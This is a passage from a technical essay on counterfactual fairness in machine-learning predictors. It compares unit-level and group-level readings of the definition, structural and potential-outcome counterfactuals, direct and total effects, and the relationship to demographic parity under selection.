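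Comparing different people can be valid. Loftus and colleagues say counterfactual fairness can be interpreted as a comparison of two hypothetical individuals with the same U and different A. If U includes everything besides A that affects the prediction, a group 1 applicant with U = 3 receives the same prediction Mara would have received in group 1. The rejected comparison fails because it matches people on X, which A affects.

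Kusner and colleagues use the same defence when x and a do not determine U. The average of a fair predictor over the possible values of U then depends on A, which they attribute to comparing different individuals. This is correct for a predictor g(U), but not for the averages that FairLearning outputs, which can differ between the two worlds for the same person.

### Counterfactual versus interventional criteria

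Loftus and colleagues sort causal fairness criteria by whether they concern individual or group effects, whether they rely on explicit structural equations, and whether they are meant for building a predictor or explaining existing decisions. They classify counterfactual fairness as an individual criterion that relies on explicit structural equations and is meant for building a predictor.

In this scheme, counterfactuals concern individuals, while distributions under the do-operator concern groups. Loftus and colleagues acknowledge that group effects are easier to defend because they don't require a joint distribution of outcomes that nobody can observe together. But they argue that people commonly understand fairness as being about how individuals are treated, and that this often requires the stronger assumptions.

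They illustrate what a group criterion can miss with a prediction that equals A or 1 − A, depending on an unobserved U_Y that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. This is the hidden coin example from the previous section in different notation. The interventional criterion P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 0)) holds even though changing A reverses everyone's prediction.

The example shows that the interventional criterion does not protect people at the unit level, but if U_Y is independent of A, neither does the standard definition (Definition 5) in this case. If we recorded U_Y in each person's file, Definition 5 would fail for everybody, while the interventional criterion, which does not condition on the file, would still hold.

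The sorting rule also has exceptions in both directions. The share of women whom an employer would have hired if they had been men is a counterfactual quantity, but it describes a group. *The Fairness Field Guide* defines the effect of treatment on the treated in this way. Conversely, suppose an insurer sets premiums by a fixed formula f(W, A), where W is the driver's age, which A does not affect. Then E[Ŷ | do(A = a), W = w] = f(w, a), so the difference between the two settings of A is the difference for each driver of age w, and we can find it without a structural equation. Loftus and colleagues accept that conditioning on features that A does not affect causes no problem.

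Both do-expressions and counterfactuals can therefore describe either individuals or groups. An expression describes individuals if the information it conditions on determines each person's prediction under both settings, and otherwise it describes a group.

### Three readings of Definition 5

Plečko and Bareinboim find the 2017 definition ambiguous and list three versions that they consider compatible with the paper:

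- The unit version requires Ŷ_a(u) = Ŷ_a'(u) for every u.
- The unit-level probabilistic version requires P(Ŷ_a(u) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a'(u) = y | X = x, A = a).
- The population version removes u, which leaves the profile-level condition.

They take the unit-level probabilistic version to be the paper's official definition, and they prove in Proposition 1 that it is equivalent to the unit version. Once we specify u, the prediction Ŷ_a(u) is a single value, so it equals y with probability 0 or 1, and conditioning on x and a adds nothing. They conclude that the original notation contains a redundant condition.

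The proof of Proposition 1 is correct, but it depends on the lower-case u, a fixed value. The 2017 definition uses a capital U, a random variable, so the proposition does not show that the standard definition is a unit-level condition.

The confusion has some basis in the 2017 paper. Kusner and colleagues write that A should not be a cause of the prediction "in any individual instance", which is the unit version. In their introduction, they instead require that the distribution over possible predictions for an individual stay the same, which is a probabilistic version.

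The phrase "distribution for an individual" may also explain why the two sides misunderstand each other. An auditor who knows only that the lender refused an applicant from group 0, so that U is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, can treat each third as a share of the refused applicants or as a degree of uncertainty about one of them. Loftus and colleagues use u for a particular unit and U for a random one, which permits either interpretation. If the probabilities express uncertainty, then Definition 5 is about one person, given everything in the file. But this does not give her a stronger guarantee, because her odds may be the same in both worlds while her actual decision still depends on her group.

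Plečko and Bareinboim object in their Proposition 2 that the version without u only requires the differences Ŷ_a(u) − Ŷ_a'(u) to average zero within a profile, whereas the unit version requires every difference to be zero. The arithmetic is correct for a yes-or-no prediction, but the consequences depend on who shares the profile.

Everyone who shares Mara's profile has U = 3, so the average difference among them equals Mara's own. Even if x and a do not determine U, the differences cannot cancel under a fixed rule f(X, A), for the reason given in the previous section. Gains and losses can offset each other only when people with the same profile already receive different predictions, because the predictor is random or uses something outside the profile.

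### Silva's reply

Silva answers that both sides of Definition 5 condition on the same actual a and x, so they describe the same people. Silva therefore calls the difference E[Ŷ_a | a, x] − E[Ŷ_a' | a, x] "fundamentally an unit-level contrast", unlike the do-comparison at a fixed x.

The contrast with the do-comparison is sound, but following the same people is not enough to make a condition unit-level. Khademi and colleagues' FACT criterion and the population-level condition also follow the same people, and nobody regards either as unit-level. Definition 5 does better because it conditions on the inputs of an ordinary predictor, but it loses this advantage if the predictor has other inputs.

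Silva accepts that the definition can hold while an individual's two predictions differ, but only in "essentially useless scenarios". The example is a predictor of the form

Ŷ_0 = g(X_0, X_1, D_0) and Ŷ_1 = g(X_0, X_1, D_1),

where D_0 and D_1 are different random inputs with the same distribution. It is hard to see why anyone would build such a predictor. In Silva's view, changing the definition to exclude it would be futile and would sacrifice the explicit link to the person's actual A and X.

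That drawback applies to the unit version, which does not mention x and a, but not to the stricter, almost-sure version in the 2017 supplement, which does. Silva considers the almost-sure version pointless too, but needs a different reason to reject it.

If D_0 and D_1 are independent draws, the excluded cases are harmless noise. But the construction also allows D_1 = 1 − D_0, which describes a lender who uses a hidden coin to decide which group to disfavor. Loftus and colleagues, with Silva as a co-author, presented a prediction with this structure in 2018 as evidence against interventional criteria. It is hard to justify treating the structure as a serious failing of a rival criterion but a curiosity for one's own. One could reply that U_Y in the 2018 example represents something about the individual, whereas D_0 and D_1 are meaningless noise. That is a real moral difference, but Definition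 5 treats both cases the same way if the file omits the variable.

The two sides also have different tasks. Silva is designing a predictor, and a designer knows the predictor's inputs and can condition on all of them. Plečko and Bareinboim want to detect discrimination in existing outcomes. Their main example uses actual salaries, which include a random term that gender and job performance do not determine. Silva objects that the example contains no predictor. The cases he calls "useless" could easily arise for salaries, as for loan repayment, because the file does not determine the outcome.

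The standard definition protects each individual when the scoring rule is fixed, as Silva argues. For real outcomes, and for decisions that use information outside the file, it protects only the distribution within a profile, as Plečko and Bareinboim argue.

### "Pearl is individual, Rubin is group"

A looser version of the dispute applies the labels "individual" and "group" to the two causal frameworks themselves. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) lists counterfactual fairness among the individual-level notions and fairness on average causal effect (FACE) among the group-level ones. Kusner and colleagues defined counterfactual fairness in Pearl's framework, while Khademi and colleagues defined FACE in Rubin's. This is easily oversimplified into the claim that Pearl's framework is for individuals and Rubin's is for groups.

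The formal definitions do not support the slogan. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) begins its definition of a Rubin causal model with a finite set of "units or individuals". A set of functions then gives each unit its potential outcomes, and a probability distribution over the units completes the model. The individual values come first, and the averages depend on the distribution. On the structural side, *The Fairness Field Guide* defines effects for the whole population, for the treated group and for any "sub-population" that shares some observation. Each framework has a quantity at every level:

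| People covered | Potential outcomes | Structural causal models |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody | average treatment effect | total causal effect |
| Everyone with the same actual A | average treatment effect on the treated | effect of treatment on the treated |
| Everyone with the same features | conditional average treatment effect | counterfactual effect, given those features |
| One person | individual treatment effect | Ŷ_1(u) − Ŷ_0(u) |

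De Lara makes the same comparison for a single ω, a complete specification of the state of the world. For that state, a structural model and a potential-outcome model each give exactly one outcome that would have occurred if A had been 1. The two outcomes may differ, but neither is an average. In De Lara's hiring example, however, the structural analyst estimates a group quantity, the average change in an application's score among people with the same work experience.

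Tang and colleagues themselves give a structural formula for path-specific counterfactual fairness that covers several levels. This variant of counterfactual fairness can count only some of the routes by which A affects a prediction. The formula compares predictions among people who share an observation O. If every route counts and O contains A and X, the formula is the standard definition. If O is empty, it becomes the population-level condition. Contrary to the slogan, Makhlouf and colleagues thought that structural models, rather than potential outcomes, could not easily express individual effects.

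The association comes from how people usually use each framework. Nobody observes both of a person's potential outcomes, so statisticians tend to choose quantities that depend only on the separate distribution of each outcome. Loftus and colleagues call models that specify only these distributions single-world models. This approach works for averages, but not for counting how many individual decisions would change.

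Whether the definition is about individuals or groups also depends on which features the analyst conditions on. *The Fairness Field Guide* presents potential outcomes with covariates that the treatment does not affect, such as a patient's age before a drug trial. If the "treatment" is race or sex, few of a lender's features meet that requirement. An analyst who conditions only on such features may have almost none to use, and would then be comparing whole groups.

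An answer about an individual also requires an assumption about how each person's two scores are related. The equation X = 2A + U includes one. A structural modeller who draws an arrow from A to X without specifying the function cannot calculate Mara's counterfactual score, but someone working with potential outcomes can if they assume that X_1 is always X_0 + 2.

The word "individual" has yet another meaning in these classifications. Tang and colleagues' individual-level category also contains individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012. It requires similar predictions for people who are similar under some chosen measure, so it compares different people in the actual world and involves no counterfactuals. The first lender satisfies it if similar applicants are those with the same score, since Mara and a group 1 applicant with a score of 3 are both refused, but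 violates it if similar applicants are those with the same U.

The surveys can be defended, though, because Tang and colleagues classify published criteria, not causal frameworks, and their labels are reasonable for the two criteria at issue. FACE is an average over the population. Tang and colleagues call counterfactual fairness "more fine-grained", and for the fixed rules that most lenders use it does apply to each person. The labels would therefore correctly inform a lender choosing between the two. But it is a mistake to extend them to everything written in the same notation. Tang and colleagues themselves class "no unresolved discrimination" as a group-level notion, although it, like counterfactual fairness, is written in Pearl's language. It requires every path from A to the prediction in a causal graph to pass through a variable that the analyst considers acceptable.

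## When changing the attribute also changes the features

No unresolved discrimination is a criterion that depends on which causal paths lead from A to a prediction. The levels of granularity concern only whom we compare, so they do not distinguish between these paths. De Lara's hiring example shows how two analysts can therefore compare the same people, with the same features, and still disagree about whether a decision is fair.

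### Two analysts of one hiring process

An employer scores job applications. Let A = 0 for women and A = 1 for men, let X be work experience, and let Y be the score. Suppose that these equations hold:

- A = U_A
- X = αA + U_X
- Y = X + βA + U_Y

U_X is an applicant's merit or effort, and U_Y, which is independent of A and X, is anything else that affects the score. α is the extra experience a man gathers compared with a woman of equal merit, and β is the number of points the employer adds to a man's score. Both analysts want to know how much the scores of people with experience x would change, on average, if their gender had been different.

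The first analyst uses the structural model. Setting A to a gives X_a = αa + U_X, and so

Y_a = X_a + βa + U_Y = (α + β)a + U_X + U_Y.

The difference Y_1 − Y_0 is α + β for every applicant, whatever their experience.

The second analyst postulates two potential outcomes, which we can write Y\*_0 and Y\*_1 to keep them apart from the structural ones. This analyst assumes consistency, positivity and conditional ignorability given experience. It follows that

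E[Y\*_1 − Y\*_0 | X = x] = E[Y | X = x, A = 1] − E[Y | X = x, A = 0] = (x + β + E[U_Y]) − (x + E[U_Y]) = β.

Neither analyst has made an error in the algebra. In this example, changing A only shifts the distribution of scores up or down, so an average change of zero is enough for fairness at the profile level. The verdicts depend on α and β:

| α | β | Structural analyst (α + β) | Analyst who assumes conditional ignorability (β) |
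|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2, unfair | 0, fair |
| 2 | −2 | 0, fair | −2, unfair |
| 0 | 0 | 0, fair | 0, fair |

The first two rows show that neither verdict implies the other. In the second row, if we ignore U_Y, a woman with merit 5 has 5 units of experience and scores 5. A man with merit 5 has 7 units, loses 2 points, and also scores 5, so the structural analyst finds that people of equal merit receive equal scores. But a man with 5 units of experience scores only 3, so the other analyst, who compares people of equal experience, finds unequal scores.

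Conditioning on more information about each applicant would not reconcile the analysts, because each analyst's number is the same for every profile. They disagree about what an employer owes applicants. De Lara notes that recruiters who correct for social inequality by preferring women with less experience but more merit are favoured under the structural verdict. Under the other verdict, only the explicit use of gender is at fault.

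### Total, direct and indirect effects

The structural analyst has found the total effect of A on Y, the change in Y when A changes along with everything it affects. The other analyst has found the direct effect, the part that does not pass through X. The rest, α, is the indirect effect.

In a linear model these are just coefficients, but the general definitions require setting two variables at once. Y_{a,x} is the outcome if we set A to a and X to x.

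- The controlled direct effect is Y_{1,x} − Y_{0,x}, where we choose x and impose it on everybody.
- The natural direct effect is Y_{1,X_0} − Y_0. We change A from 0 to 1 but leave each person's X at the value it would have had under A = 0.
- The indirect effect is Y_1 − Y_{1,X_0}. We keep A at 1 and let X move from X_0 to X_1.

The natural direct effect and the indirect effect add up to the total effect, Y_1 − Y_0.

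The best-known case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. Within departments, however, the statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues found no significant difference between the sexes. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) describes how later writers read this result as a finding about the direct effect, with department as X. Pearl's version of the natural direct effect is a thought experiment in which the women keep their choice of department but change the sex on the application form.

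If no hidden factor influences more than one of the three variables, the average natural direct effect for Berkeley is

Σ_x [P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = 0)] · P(X = x | A = 0),

where Y = 1 means admission. This is a weighted average over departments, so it has the weakness of any average. As Bhadane and colleagues point out, it can be zero when one department favours men and another favours women. Granularity therefore matters for direct effects as well as total ones.

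The statistician William Kruskal raised another objection to the Berkeley analysis: comparing men and women within a department can give the wrong answer if some unrecorded factor affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. For example, suppose only unusually well-prepared women apply to engineering, while men of all abilities do. Equal admission rates there could hide discrimination against the women.

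The standard definition of counterfactual fairness, Definition 5, compares total effects. Under this definition, Berkeley's admissions would generally be unfair if an applicant's sex influenced her choice of department and thereby her chance of admission, even if every department ignored sex. American law has doctrines that support both counting and ignoring such indirect effects. Plečko and Bareinboim connect the direct effect with disparate treatment, which depends on whether a similarly situated person outside the protected class would have fared better. Disparate impact concerns unequal outcomes from neutral rules, though an employer can defend some of these rules as necessary to the business.

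### When the two analysts must agree

De Lara's Theorem 1 explains the disagreement for a general outcome equation, Y = f(A, X, U_Y). It assumes positivity, that Y affects neither A nor X, and that U_Y is independent of the background variables behind A and X. Then, for any potential outcomes that satisfy conditional ignorability, Y\*_a has the same joint distribution with A and X as

f(a, X, U_Y).

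The structural counterfactual is

Y_a = f(a, X_a, U_Y).

The two expressions differ only in the second input. The first uses the person's actual X, and the second uses the X the person would have had under A = a.

1. By conditional ignorability and consistency, Y\*_a has the same distribution among people with X = x and A = a' as Y has among people with X = x and A = a.
2. For people with X = x and A = a, the equation gives Y = f(a, x, U_Y).
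3. U_Y is independent of A and X, so f(a, x, U_Y) has the same distribution in every group. Y\*_a therefore has the distribution of f(a, x, U_Y) in each profile that contains x, whatever the actual attribute.

Philosophers call the first kind of comparison *ceteris paribus*, with other things equal, and the second *mutatis mutandis*, after changing what has to change. The structural counterfactual holds the background variables fixed, while conditional ignorability in effect holds the features fixed.

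If A does not affect X, then X_a = X and the two models are single-outcome equivalent (Corollary 1), which is the weakest of De Lara's three levels of agreement. In a drug trial, the treatment usually does not affect the recorded features, because they are things like a patient's age and weight before treatment. This may explain why so many statisticians treat the two kinds of counterfactual as interchangeable.

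Even then, the models can give different effects for individuals. Suppose A does not affect X, Y = A + X + U_Y, and U_Y is normally distributed around zero. In the structural model, moving from group 0 to group 1 raises everyone's outcome by exactly 1. De Lara constructs an alternative in which changing a person's group also reverses the sign of U_Y. The normal distribution is symmetric, so each potential outcome keeps its distribution and the average effect is still 1. But in this alternative, moving someone with U_Y = 1 from group 0 to group 1 lowers their outcome by 1.

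If A affects X, the two analysts generally disagree even about distributions, except when the outcome does not actually respond to the change in X. Dropping the assumption that U_Y is independent of A and X rarely makes them agree. In the hiring example, doing so adds the difference between men's and women's average U_Y at experience x to the second analyst's answer, and the two answers then match only if that difference equals α.

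The same problem can arise when the attribute is something other than gender or race. In another of De Lara's examples, A is smoking, a gene affects both smoking and health, and smoking raises blood pressure by α, which lowers a health score by α. Smoking also changes the score directly by β, which is negative. An analyst who assumes conditional ignorability given both the gene and blood pressure finds β, but the total effect is β − α. An analyst who conditions on the gene alone would find the total effect. In a medical study, the analyst can often avoid the problem by leaving out features that come after the treatment, but with race or sex that might mean leaving out nearly every feature in the data.

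### For a predictor, conditional ignorability leads to unawareness

Now replace the outcome with a prediction from a fixed rule, Ŷ = g(X, A). Under conditional ignorability and positivity, consider the people with X = x and A = a, and write Ŷ\*_a' for their potential prediction under a'. Its distribution matches that of the actual prediction among people with X = x and A = a'. All of those people receive g(x, a'), so Ŷ\*_a' = g(x, a') with probability one. The actual prediction is g(x, a). Definition 5, written with these potential outcomes, therefore becomes

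g(x, a) = g(x, a')

for every x that occurs. A rule that meets this condition makes no use of A, so the condition is fairness through unawareness. Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness as an alternative to unawareness, but one extra assumption turns their formula into it.

The two red-car predictors show that the unawareness test and counterfactual fairness in the structural model can give opposite verdicts. The rule 3(X − 2A) is fair in the structural model because X − 2A recovers aggressiveness. It fails the unawareness test because its prediction rises from 9 to 15 when we keep X = 5 and change A from 1 to 0. The rule 1.5X passes the unawareness test because A is not an input, but it fails in the structural model because the driver's preference for red cars would have been weaker in the other group.

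Both rules are fixed, so both tests apply to each person. This rules out the explanation that one test concerns individuals and the other groups.

An analyst who accepts the structural equations cannot also assume that their counterfactuals satisfy conditional ignorability. That assumption requires the potential prediction Ŷ_1 to be independent of the actual group among people with the same score. In the loan example, every applicant from group 0 with a score of 3 would get the loan under A = 1, but no applicant from group 1 with that score would. The assumption is therefore false for the counterfactuals in Mara's complaint.

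The distinction between total and direct effects also makes sense of a comparison that both sides rejected in the debate about individuals and groups. For a fixed rule,

E[Ŷ | do(A = 1), X = x] − E[Ŷ | do(A = 0), X = x] = g(x, 1) − g(x, 0).

Silva's objection is right if we read the comparison as a total effect. But De Lara shows that the same kind of expression gives β in the hiring example, and the right side above is the controlled direct effect of A on the prediction. The comparison correctly gave a direct effect of −2 for the predictor that reports U, which is computed as X − 2A, and 0 for the lender's rule, which ignores A.

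### Flipping the attribute in practice

Many practitioners test a predictor by changing the recorded attribute and leaving the rest of the file alone. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, turn this test into a correction. Their method runs a trained model twice on each file, once with A = 0 and once with A = 1, and reports the average:

½[g(x, 0) + g(x, 1)].

The correction is meant for cases such as a lender that buys credit scores from another company and cannot retrain the model. It changes each prediction by half the difference that flipping A makes, so if flipping A makes no difference to a model's predictions, the correction leaves them as they are.

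Arévalo and Oliva cite the 2017 definition but replace it with g(x, a) = g(x, a'), which they present as a simplified version for systems whose causal structure is unknown. They state that their use of "counterfactual" is "purely operational" and requires no structural causal model. However, the replacement is not a weaker or approximate form of the original, and the correction can make a counterfactually fair predictor unfair. Applied to the fair red-car rule 3(X − 2A), the correction produces 3X − 3. The driver who had a prediction of 9 in both worlds now has 12 in the actual world and 6 in the counterfactual one.

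The counterfactually fair representation recomputes the features for each value of A before averaging them. Attribute flipping would instead use Mara's actual score of 3 for both values, and the lender would still refuse her because its rule never used A.

In the experiments, the correction narrowed the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions but did not close it. On the COMPAS data, which come from American criminal justice records, it reduced a logistic regression's gap from 23.6 percentage points to 16.3. On census income data, the gap fell from 18.7 points to 11.6, while accuracy dropped only from 84.6% to 84.3%. The corrected prediction depends on x alone, so the remaining gaps must come from differences in the features. Arévalo and Oliva acknowledge that indirect effects remain.

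The corrected prediction is provably independent of A if the features are, but this independence does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. With two coins that always land opposite, X is independent of A and the rule Ŷ = X passes any flipping test, yet every person's prediction would have been different in the other group. Flipping A is a good way to find direct use of the attribute, and it needs no causal model, but a lender should not present the result as evidence that the attribute makes no difference.

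### Equal pay that hides two opposite effects

Plečko and Bareinboim use a salary example to argue that total effects are the wrong target. A startup sets salaries partly by performance, but the executive in charge has a subconscious bias in favour of men. With A = 1 for men, X for performance and Y for salary, the equations are

X = −A + U_X and Y = A + X + U_Y.

This is the hiring model with α = −1 and β = 1. A woman with U_X = 2 and U_Y = 0 performs at 2 and earns 2. If she had been a man, she would have performed at 1 but received an extra point for being a man, so she would still have earned 2. The bias cancels the women's advantage in performance, so the total effect is zero for every employee, and both the standard definition and the unit-level condition hold. But a man who performed at 2 would earn 3.

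Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that a measure that combines several effects can be zero even when none of those effects is zero. A company that adjusted salaries until the total effect was zero might introduce discrimination to offset a legitimate difference.

Silva, who is discussing predictions rather than actual salaries, replies that the best fair prediction here is U_X, which equals X + A. Like the fair red-car rule, this formula uses A only to recover a background variable. In Silva's view, anyone who would rather base the prediction on X than on U_X has chosen the wrong thing to filter out.

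The reply is consistent, but it does not remove the problem. X + A is also the average salary that the biased executive pays to employees with a given performance and gender, so the fair predictor reproduces the bias in full. In the red-car case, subtracting 2A removes the effect of a taste in cars that has nothing to do with accidents. Here, adding A gives men credit for work they did not do, unless the performance gap is unjust, for instance because managers underrate men. The equations are the same whether or not the gap is unjust, so somebody has to decide whether the route through performance is acceptable.

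Path-specific counterfactual fairness builds this decision into the definition. Suppose we accept the route from A through X to the prediction and object only to the direct one. The condition is then

P(Ŷ_{a,X_a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{a',X_a} = y | X = x, A = a).

On the right-hand side, we change A to a' but leave X at the value it has under a. By consistency, that value is x for everyone in the profile. For a fixed rule, the condition is therefore g(x, a) = g(x, a'), the same formula we got from conditional ignorability. Here the analyst reaches it by openly judging that A's influence on X is acceptable, whereas an analyst who assumes conditional ignorability can reach it without mentioning that influence.

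A rule that meets this condition can still reflect some of the bias in the salaries it was fitted to. If the startup's analyst predicts salary from performance alone by linear regression, men and women with the same performance get the same prediction. But if U_X has variance 1 and half the staff are men, the slope is 0.8, although the executive pays 1 for each point of performance. High performers are more often women, whom the executive underpays, so the regression undervalues high performance.

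Path-specific fairness differs from unawareness when some features are acceptable and others are not. Silva describes a model in which A affects X, and both A and X affect a second feature Z. We want to allow the influence of A that passes through X but block its direct influence on Z. The predictor can then use X unchanged, but must use versions of Z computed with A fixed at chosen values.

Suppose X is experience and Z is a manager's rating, with Z = X + 2A + U_Z. A woman with X = 4 and Z = 7 and a man with X = 4 and Z = 9 both have U_Z = 3. With A fixed at 0, each has a rating of 7, so the predictor gives them the same prediction. An unaware predictor would use their actual ratings, 7 and 9. Silva cautions that such corrections are easy to describe but hard to carry out because they require the equation for Z.

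### Can anyone change a person's race or sex?

Holland's restriction, often summarised as "no causation without manipulation", would prevent the disagreement because it rules out asking what Mara's score would have been in another group. De Lara reports that some researchers take the restriction to imply that features must be fixed before the treatment. In that case, under the other assumptions of Corollary 1, the two kinds of counterfactual have the same single-outcome distributions.

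James Greiner and Rubin, who accept the restriction, proposed in 2011 that researchers study perceived race or sex instead. The treatment then begins when a decision-maker first perceives the applicant's race or sex. Education and experience come earlier, so the treatment cannot affect them. Experimenters can also vary perceptions, as the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did in 2004 by changing the names on job applications.

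In the hiring example, both analysts would then find β, because the question no longer includes α, the effect of gender on experience. Excluding α is reasonable in a lawsuit against one employer, who did not cause the difference in experience, but it is poorly suited to Kusner and colleagues' aim of keeping earlier injustice out of predictions.

De Lara notes that the perception of an attribute may depend on the features, for instance if an employer guesses race from a school or an address. If certain features always lead to the same guess, positivity fails, because the data contain no one with those features and a different perceived race for comparison.

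Kusner and colleagues answered doubts about race as a cause by pointing out that experimenters can change how others perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reply that people do not agree on what they are perceiving. Before we suppose that a Latina applicant had been white, we need an account of what being Latina is. They consider three views of race, namely that it is a biological kind, that it does not exist, and that societies created it through history and power. They argue that only the first, which science has discredited, is compatible with changing a person's race while keeping everything else about them the same.

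Part of this objection misreads counterfactual fairness. Kasirzadeh and Smart take it to assume that a person's other features stay the same. This is true of attribute flipping, but in Definition 5 the features change with A. Kasirzadeh and Smart's conclusion about social accounts of race also seems hasty. Someone who thinks race consists in how a society classifies people can still ask how a person's life would have gone under a different classification. But the two also ask how we know which things do not depend on race, and this question does apply to the structural approach. Splitting a score into a part due to A and a part called merit assumes that a person's merit would be the same if their race had been different from birth.

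Silva rejects a common form of the manipulability objection, that no aspect of race can be a cause because race has many aspects and no single intervention controls them all. The conclusion does not follow, because we can study one aspect at a time. However, each aspect gives a different counterfactual, so the analyst must specify which aspect A stands for.

De Lara adds that whether an attribute can be manipulated is separate from its place in the causal order. Only the causal order matters for the agreement between the two analysts. For example, nobody can assign people a height, but a study could easily include height as A together with features that height does not affect, such as sex.

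### The assumption makes the difference, not the notation

De Lara warns against concluding that structural models measure total effects and potential outcomes measure direct ones. A structural model can also express the direct effect in the hiring example, as E[Y_{1,x} − Y_{0,x}], which sets both gender and experience. Alternatively, we can replace A with a in the equation for Y only, which gives f(a, X, U_Y), the expression in Theorem 1.

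An analyst can also find the total effect with potential outcomes, in the same notation, by changing only the assumption. The new assumption is plain ignorability, which means that A is independent of Y\*_0 and Y\*_1 without conditioning on experience. The average effect is then E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]. If men and women have the same distribution of merit, this equals α + β, as in the structural analysis.

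The formal equivalence of the two frameworks does not determine which assumption to make. When α is not zero, a structural model can represent the second analyst's potential outcomes, but it is not the model that generated the data. De Lara distinguishes two practices. Some researchers define potential outcomes through interventions on A in the true structural model, and must derive properties such as conditional ignorability from that model. Others assume those properties directly, and their assumptions determine what "had A been a" means. De Lara considers both legitimate but asks researchers to state which they follow, and criticises surveys of causal fairness that use one notation for both.

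## Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity

An auditor can check demographic parity by comparing approval rates across groups. Checking counterfactual fairness requires a causal model, and De Lara's two analysts show how much the result can depend on which model is chosen. Approval rates alone can't settle whether a decision is counterfactually fair, because each criterion implies the other only under extra assumptions, which differ between the two directions.

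### From counterfactual fairness to parity

Here, A is ignorable if a person's actual group is independent of each potential prediction Ŷ_a. If A is ignorable and a predictor satisfies Definition 5, demographic parity follows in four steps.

1. By consistency, P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ_a = y | A = a).
2. By counterfactual fairness, Ŷ_a and Ŷ_a' have the same distribution in every profile. Averaging over the profiles in group a gives P(Ŷ_a = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ_a' = y | A = a).
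3. By ignorability, P(Ŷ_a' = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ_a' = y | A = a').
4. By consistency again, the last expression is P(Ŷ = y | A = a').

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) give essentially this proof in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*. The supplement by Kusner and colleagues had already covered a special case, in which X = αA + U, U is independent of A, and the predictor uses only U. They called counterfactual fairness "a counterfactual analog of demographic parity".

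The averaging in step 2 leaves only the group-level condition, and we can reverse the steps to derive that condition from parity. So if A is ignorable, parity is equivalent to group-level fairness and is weaker than Definition 5 in the same way. The two coins that always land opposite therefore also show that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness.

Kusner and colleagues also warn about predictors that average over an uncertain U. In the earlier FairLearning example, the algorithm outputs 0 and 1 equally often in group 0 and always outputs 1/2 in group 1. The group means agree, as they must when U is independent of A, but the distributions differ, so demographic parity fails. This is consistent with the proof, because the averaged prediction is not counterfactually fair either.

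Auditors can use the implication as a test: if A is ignorable and parity fails, the decisions are not counterfactually fair, whatever the structural equations are. Bhadane and colleagues prove the implication for the Berkeley admissions under the usual assumption of no hidden common causes, so the gap between the admission rates of 44.2% and 34.6% is evidence against counterfactual fairness there. Kruskal's hidden factor, which affects both department choice and admission, does not change this, because it leaves sex ignorable. However, the test applies only to the total effect. A university that ignored sex within every department could still have the gap, even though it would satisfy the path-specific version of counterfactual fairness that accepts the influence of sex on department choice.

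### Sorted and selected populations

Without ignorability, a rule can be perfectly fair to each person and still produce the largest possible gap between groups. Among the sorted applicants, U is 1 or 2 in group 0 and 3 or 4 in group 1. A lender who grants a loan exactly when U is at least 3 approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. The rule is still fair at the unit level, because changing A changes nobody's U.

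Selection can cause the same failure where A is ignorable in the population as a whole. Return to the unsorted population, in which U takes the values 1 to 4 equally often in both groups and X = 2A + U, and suppose that only people with a score of at least 3 apply. The applicants from group 0 then have U = 3 or 4, while those from group 1 have any value of U. Two rules give opposite results:

| Rule | Approved in group 0 | Approved in group 1 | Mara in group 0 (score 3) | Mara in group 1 (score 5) |
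|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant if U is at least 3 | 100% | 50% | granted | granted |
| Grant to the better-scoring half of each group's applicants | 50% | 50% | refused | granted |

The rule based on U is counterfactually fair and violates parity. The rule based on rank satisfies parity and is unfair to Mara.

An analyst who sees only applicants, and assumes ignorability among them, could get both verdicts wrong. The assumption implies that applicants from group 0 would have scored 3, 4, 5 and 6 equally often had they been in group 1, as that group's actual applicants did. In fact, they would all have scored 5 or 6. If the analyst also assumes that people keep their rank, Mara's score of 3 becomes a 3 or a 4, and the rule based on rank looks fair.

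Fawkes and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that A is ignorable in the whole population and consider the models used in most of the fairness literature, in which the background variables are independent of one another and A shares no causes with any other variable. Such a model can reproduce the true counterfactuals of the selected people if and only if A is still ignorable among them. If it is not, some truly fair predictors violate parity on the selected data, but every predictor that is fair according to such a model satisfies parity. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that in many applications these models guarantee only parity.

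Ignorability still holds if there is no selection, as in a census, or if the sample is random. Otherwise, the effects of selection must cancel exactly. Law-school applicants are not a random sample, because grades and test scores influence who applies. Ignorability among them would mean that the men who applied, had they been born female, would all have gone to college, taken the entrance exam and had the same distribution of results as the women who applied. Fawkes and colleagues note that hardly anyone would believe this about the 1950s.

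Ignorability among the selected provably fails in the popular Adult dataset, which contains everyone in a 1994 American census extract who meets certain conditions, such as working more than zero hours. Women were 50.9% of the population but are 33% of the records, so a woman's chance of inclusion was 0.475 times a man's. Ignorability would require any woman's chance of inclusion, divided by the average for women, to equal the chance she would have had as a man, divided by the average for men. A woman who meets the conditions is certain to be included, so as a man she would have needed a probability of 1/0.475, or about 2.1, which is impossible.

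The same test is inconclusive for the law-school data. A conclusive result would require a set of women whose chance of inclusion exceeded 0.789 (the paper's calculation, though its summary table gives 0.753), and no rule guarantees inclusion. The argument against ignorability there is that an exact cancellation is unlikely, which seems persuasive but is not a proof.

All of this assumes that birth sex is close to random in the general population. Fawkes and colleagues do not assume the same for race, because a child's race is associated with the parents' education, wealth and neighbourhood from birth.

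### Must the causes of a protected attribute be protected too?

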